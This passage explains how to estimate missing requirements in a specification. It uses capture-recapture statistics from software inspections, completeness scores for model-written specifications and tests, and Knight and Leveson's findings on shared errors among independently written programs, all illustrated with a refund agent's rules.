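Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspections in the early 1990s. Their inspectors searched design documents separately before each review meeting. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimated totals seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, which is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate.

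Briand and colleagues ran a stronger test on requirements documents with a known number of defects. One was a 17-page specification for a cash machine, with 29 defects its writers had introduced by accident. Software professionals at NASA had searched the documents individually. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these inspectors, calculated the estimates for each team, and compared them with the true numbers.

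The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the recommended formulas had a median error of 5% to 16%. Two auditors, as in the shop's example, are therefore too few for a reliable estimate.

The recommended formulas allow for some defects being harder to find than others. One of them, the jackknife, relies on the number of defects that only one inspector found, since a large number suggests that many others escaped everyone. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors who find *D* different defects, *f* of which only one inspector found, the estimate is

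*N* = *D* + *f*(*k* − 1)/*k*

If four auditors find 20 omissions, 8 of which were each found by only one auditor, the estimated total is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26.

A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* by Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field lacked practical experience with it. All these results concern defects in general. Missing requirements may vary more in how hard they are to find, because, unlike a badly worded sentence, they leave no text for an inspector to see.

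Asking the inspectors for an estimate may work about as well. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, with a median error of zero. Individual estimates could still have been far off in either direction. An auditor also has less evidence to use when she estimates how many rules nobody thought of.

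### Counting the wrong behavior that a draft allows

Testers can also measure gaps by collecting examples of wrong behavior and checking how many of them the specification rules out:

completeness score = wrong behaviors rejected ÷ all wrong behaviors tried

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) used this measure for postconditions, which are statements about what must be true after a program has run. The researchers asked models to write postconditions for 164 short programming exercises. A condition such as "the result is an integer" may be correct but allow nearly any wrong answer, so they also needed to measure how much each condition excluded.

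The researchers obtained wrong programs by having GPT-3.5 attempt each exercise 200 times and keeping the attempts that failed the tests. They also asked it for 200 programs with deliberate errors, and discarded any program that failed exactly the same tests as another. GPT-4's correct postconditions rejected 85% of all the wrong programs on average, but only 52% when the prompt asked for simpler conditions. The most common kind of condition in a sample the researchers examined by hand checked only the type of the result, and this kind rejected just 27%.

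Scores were lower when Endres and colleagues counted only the natural mistakes. GPT-4's average fell from 85% to 81% with the ordinary prompt and from 52% to 40% with the simpler one. This supports Musa's objection that planted faults are easier to find. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the measure.

*CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version to 2,494 programming problems and 500 issues from large software projects. A specification counts as correct only if it accepts every valid example, and as complete only if it rejects every invalid one. For the programming problems, the invalid examples include inputs that break the problem's rules and wrong outputs from three models' solutions.

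On these problems, 82.0% of GPT-5-mini's specifications were correct, 59.7% were complete and 47.0% were both. Its specifications still rejected 95.5% of the invalid examples on average, so the average score can be high even when many specifications have gaps. A refund agent's specification could rule out most wrong behaviors and still allow the agent to pay strangers.

Testers need valid examples too, because a specification that rejects everything counts as complete by this measure, just as an agent that refused every refund would never pay a fraudulent one. On the issues from large projects, 58.6% of GPT-5's specifications were complete but only 18.8% were correct. Many models' specifications were too strict or failed to run, for example because they referred to code they had not imported. Newer models than those in the benchmark may write better specifications, but testers will still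 need to measure both completeness and correctness.

The manager can calculate a similar score for R1 to R4. Suppose she and a model write 40 conversations in which the agent does something wrong, and a judge model checks each one against the rules. The rules forbid 26 of the 40, so the score is 65%. She then sorts the other 14:

| Wrong behavior that the rules allow | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Paying a stranger's card | 6 |
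| Freezing an honest customer's account | 5 |
| Sending a second refund | 3 |

These 14 conversations reveal three missing requirements. Adding a rule about cards would raise the score to 32 out of 40, or 80%. If she had written only one conversation about strangers' cards, the same rule would have raised the score much less. The score measures the share of sampled behaviors that the rules exclude, so she can't convert it directly into a number of missing requirements.

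The score also depends on where the wrong behaviors come from. If the model creates all 40 by breaking the existing rules, for example by paying on day 31 or refusing a valid claim, R1 to R4 will reject every one and score 100%. Anyone who sees the wrong behaviors before writing the rules can also write them to block only those examples. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which uses a similar measure, accordingly describes it as a proxy for how much behavior a specification covers, not a definitive measure of its completeness.

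### Gaps that high scores hide

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much coverage and mutation scores can miss. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B each used four ways of working to write tests for 895 complex Java functions, producing 14,320 sets of tests in total. Programmers usually judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and by mutation score, the share of artificial faults that they detect. Shi and colleagues instead listed the particular inputs, paths and results that the tests ought to check.

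Tests can achieve full branch coverage and still miss an important input. Suppose a function has one branch for text that is empty or null (no text object at all) and another for ordinary text. Tests with empty and ordinary text run both branches but don't check what happens with null. The models' tests supplied null in 34.8% of the cases where it was relevant, negative numbers in 23.8% and empty values in 38.8%, but covered true and false in more than 93%.

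The mutation score missed other gaps. For error-handling code, PIT, a standard tool, gave the tests a score of 44.5%, while Shi and colleagues' more targeted measure gave 10.0%. PIT also created artificial faults for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately report an error. Shi and colleagues could create them for 98.2%, and the tests scored 47.5% on those faults. A tester who relied on PIT would have learned almost nothing about how well the tests checked these statements, because its score counts only the faults it creates.

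These figures describe tests of code, not requirements in a specification. The manager can still use the same approach and report results for each kind of situation, such as ordinary refunds, outages, frozen accounts and unusual recipients, instead of one overall percentage.

### Shared errors

Capture-recapture can fail even when two auditors never speak to each other. The formula assumes that one auditor is no more likely to find an omission if the other has found it. But both will probably notice the obvious omissions and overlook the subtle ones.

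Suppose a draft lacks 20 requirements. Ten are easy, and each auditor has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other ten are hard, and the chance is 10%. On average, each auditor finds 9 easy omissions and 1 hard one. Their lists have 8.1 easy omissions and 0.1 hard ones in common, or 8.2 in total. The estimate is

10 × 10/8.2 = 12.2

Together they have found 11.8, so the search seems almost finished although about 8 omissions remain. This table shows how a larger overlap reduces the estimate when the auditors still find 12 and 9:

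| Findings in common | Known omissions | Estimated total | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| 6 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 8 | 13 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If the two auditors' lists overlap completely, the auditors may have found every missing requirement or they may share blind spots, and it's impossible to tell which from the lists alone.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the odds ratio. Let *a* be the number of omissions that both auditors find, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one or only the other finds, and *d* the number that neither finds. The odds ratio is *ad*/*bc*, and it equals 1 when the auditors are independent. Rearranging gives

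*d* = odds ratio × *bc*/*a*

In the original example, *a* is 6, *b* is 6 and *c* is 3, so *bc*/*a* is 3. If the odds ratio is 1, 3 omissions remain. If it is 4, 12 remain and the total is 27 instead of 18. The manager can't calculate the odds ratio from her auditors' lists because it depends on *d*, the number she wants to estimate. A ratio above 1 would make Chapman's estimate too low, and Sangnawakij and colleagues consider this the most likely case in practice.

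### Independently written programs

The best-known evidence on shared errors comes from a test of N-version programming. In this technique, separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. It works well if the versions seldom fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from the same kind of radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference version.

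Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One of the shared faults was an omission. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle formed at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student left out one of these cases. Knight and Leveson say the specification didn't cause the fault. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and note that the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been difficult.

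Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Testing may also have removed more of the individual mistakes than the shared ones, which would exaggerate how often programmers make the same error. The experiment still shows that people who work separately can fail on the same cases far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in the technique by making extra versions cheap. But models also seem to miss the same things. In the study by Shi and colleagues, null, negative and empty inputs were the three least-covered categories for all four models. The study didn't report how often two models missed the same individual item, so its results don't provide an odds ratio. But this shared weakness is enough to make a capture-recapture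 estimate too low.

### Making auditors more independent

Replacing one auditor with a different model is easy, but the evidence gives little reason to expect the two auditors to miss requirements independently. The blind spots that Shi and colleagues found recurred across model families. At the consulting company, three models missed some of the same requirements because the documents barely mentioned them. Two models that read the same documents will probably share such gaps.

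Using different people may not be enough either. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of similar systems made several of the same mistakes as others. The students had varied backgrounds, but all worked on the same task from the same specification. A cashier and a lawyer might differ more, because each knows things about refunds that the other doesn't, though the experiment didn't test this.

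Using separate sources addresses the gaps in any one document. One auditor could start from the payment provider's contract and the other from an interview with the cashier. But the sources have to be independent. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote three specifications in three different languages, and they call the independence of those specifications "syntactic only". Three prompts that give one model the same meeting minutes would have much the same weakness.

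The evidence for changing the method is somewhat better. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Gemma supplied null inputs in 33%, 31% and 22% of relevant cases. When they had to plan the tests first, the figures rose to 66%, 62% and 33%. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, planning made a much larger difference than switching between the two models. In the rubric experiments, searching from several angles similarly found more missing criteria than repeating one search. These results show that a new method can find different things, but none of the experiments measured the odds ratio between two auditors.

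Auditors can also differ too much for capture-recapture to work. If one looks only for ways to lose money and the other only for threats to privacy, their lists will hardly overlap. With 12 and 9 findings and only 1 in common, the simple formula gives 108 omissions and Chapman's gives 64. Dividing the work like this may be the best way to find omissions, but it makes the estimate far too high. When the goal is an estimate, both auditors should search the whole draft, even if they use different methods.

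The manager can use seeded omissions to check how dependent the auditors are, because the number of seeds neither auditor found is known. Suppose one auditor finds 10 of the 20 seeds, the other finds 8, and 6 are on both lists. Then 4 seeds are only on the first list, 2 are only on the second, and 8 are on neither. The odds ratio is 6 × 8/(4 × 2) = 6. If the same ratio applies to the real omissions, 6 × 3 = 18 of them remain, instead of the 3 estimated by assuming the auditors are independent, and the total is 33 instead of 18.

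Twenty seeds are too few to measure the ratio precisely. If the auditors had found one fewer seed in common, the ratio would have been 5 × 7/(5 × 3) = 2.3, and the estimated total would have been 22. Briand and colleagues also tried to correct their estimates using errors from earlier inspections, but ran into theoretical limits that their data confirmed. The manager should therefore present 18 as a probable minimum and report 22 and 33 alongside it to show how much the estimate depends on what both auditors overlook.
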